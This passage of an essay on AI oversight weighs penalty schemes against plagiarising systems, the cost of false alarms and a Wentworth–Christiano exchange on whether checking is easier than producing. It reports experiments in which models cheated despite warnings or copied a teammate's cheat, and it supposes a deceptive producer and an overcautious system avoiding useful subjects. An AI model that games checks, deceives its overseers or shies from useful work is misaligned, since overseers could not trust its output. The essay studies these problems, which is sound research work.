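For $g=1$ and $p=0.001$, the penalty must exceed 999. An overseer who compares ten random books out of a million has a detection probability of 0.00001, so the penalty must exceed 99,999. The overseer never has to read the rest of the library, which makes the proposal attractive for a checker with little context.

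The proposal works only if at least one possible check would reveal the fault and the system correctly anticipates the penalty. Systems would find it hard to learn to anticipate the penalty through trial and error. If each copied essay had a 0.00001 probability of being detected, a system could copy 10,000 essays and still have about a 90 percent chance of never being penalized. Until it was penalized, it would have evidence only that copying is worthwhile.

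Some faults are so hard to find that the required penalty becomes absurdly large. An overseer could test the SHA-256 string by trying one random text of 20 characters. With 95 possible characters in each position, there are about $4\times10^{39}$ such texts, so the penalty would have to be about $4\times10^{39}$ times the gain.

Large penalties also make false alarms costly. If the check wrongly flags honest work with probability $q$, honest work has an expected score of $-qL$, and the condition becomes

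$$L>\frac{g\,(1-p)}{p-q}.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.0001$, the penalty must exceed 1,110, and an honest system loses about 0.11 points per essay on average. If the check flags honest work as often as copied work, no penalty is large enough.

Saunders worries about a related problem, in which a system that has not read the whole library avoids subjects where its essay might resemble some book by accident. It would write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because far more books discuss Shakespeare, even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. It would also favor work whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect. An overseer who knew the probability of detection in each case could adjust the penalty for copying to remove these incentives, but that probability is rarely easy to know. Saunders suggests using a low estimate, which would still deter deliberate copying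 but would only partly prevent the excessive caution.

Recent experiments suggest that current models do not respond to threats as reliably as the calculation assumes. When Kouremetis added a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight of the 22 models still reached some answers by cheating, and the warnings made four of them cheat more. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the shared record labelled it rejected. Neither experiment trained the models with a penalty, so neither directly tests Saunders's proposal.

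### Whether checking is easier in general

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the common view that checking is generally easier than producing. He thought the view came from a class of problems that computer scientists define by their solutions being easy to check. His counterexample was writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

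Several readers objected that the comparison was unfair, because someone who writes a program that stops usually knows why it stops. For example, a program might look for the prime factors of a 2,000-digit number by trying every possible divisor, then stop if there are exactly two prime factors and otherwise run forever. A producer who made the number by multiplying two primes knows that the program will stop. A checker who has only the program has no practical way to tell, but could confirm it quickly if given the two primes. More generally, a checker who has all the producer's information can repeat the producer's work, so checking need not take much more effort than producing. Checking becomes much harder when the producer withholds some of that information.

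Christiano replied that people who delegate work don't have to accept every correct result. If they ask for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one they get will stop, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Wentworth answered that a producer who wants to deceive will look for programs that seem certain to stop but don't. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. He also thought that people would rarely notice faults that are very hard to check for, so not having seen many is weak evidence that they are rare.

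Christiano thought researchers could test this by looking for faults that take one, ten or 100 hours to recognise, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security flaw can prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest for programs that appear harmless but are not, and found that even a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

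His reply is convincing for many programs, because a good programmer can usually write one whose behaviour is clear from the code. It does not help with plagiarism, because an essay's originality depends on what has been written elsewhere, which a checker cannot see from the essay. A checker who sends back every essay that is not obviously original will send them all back. The sleep study has the same problem, because no rewording of the report can prove how many analyses the researcher left out.
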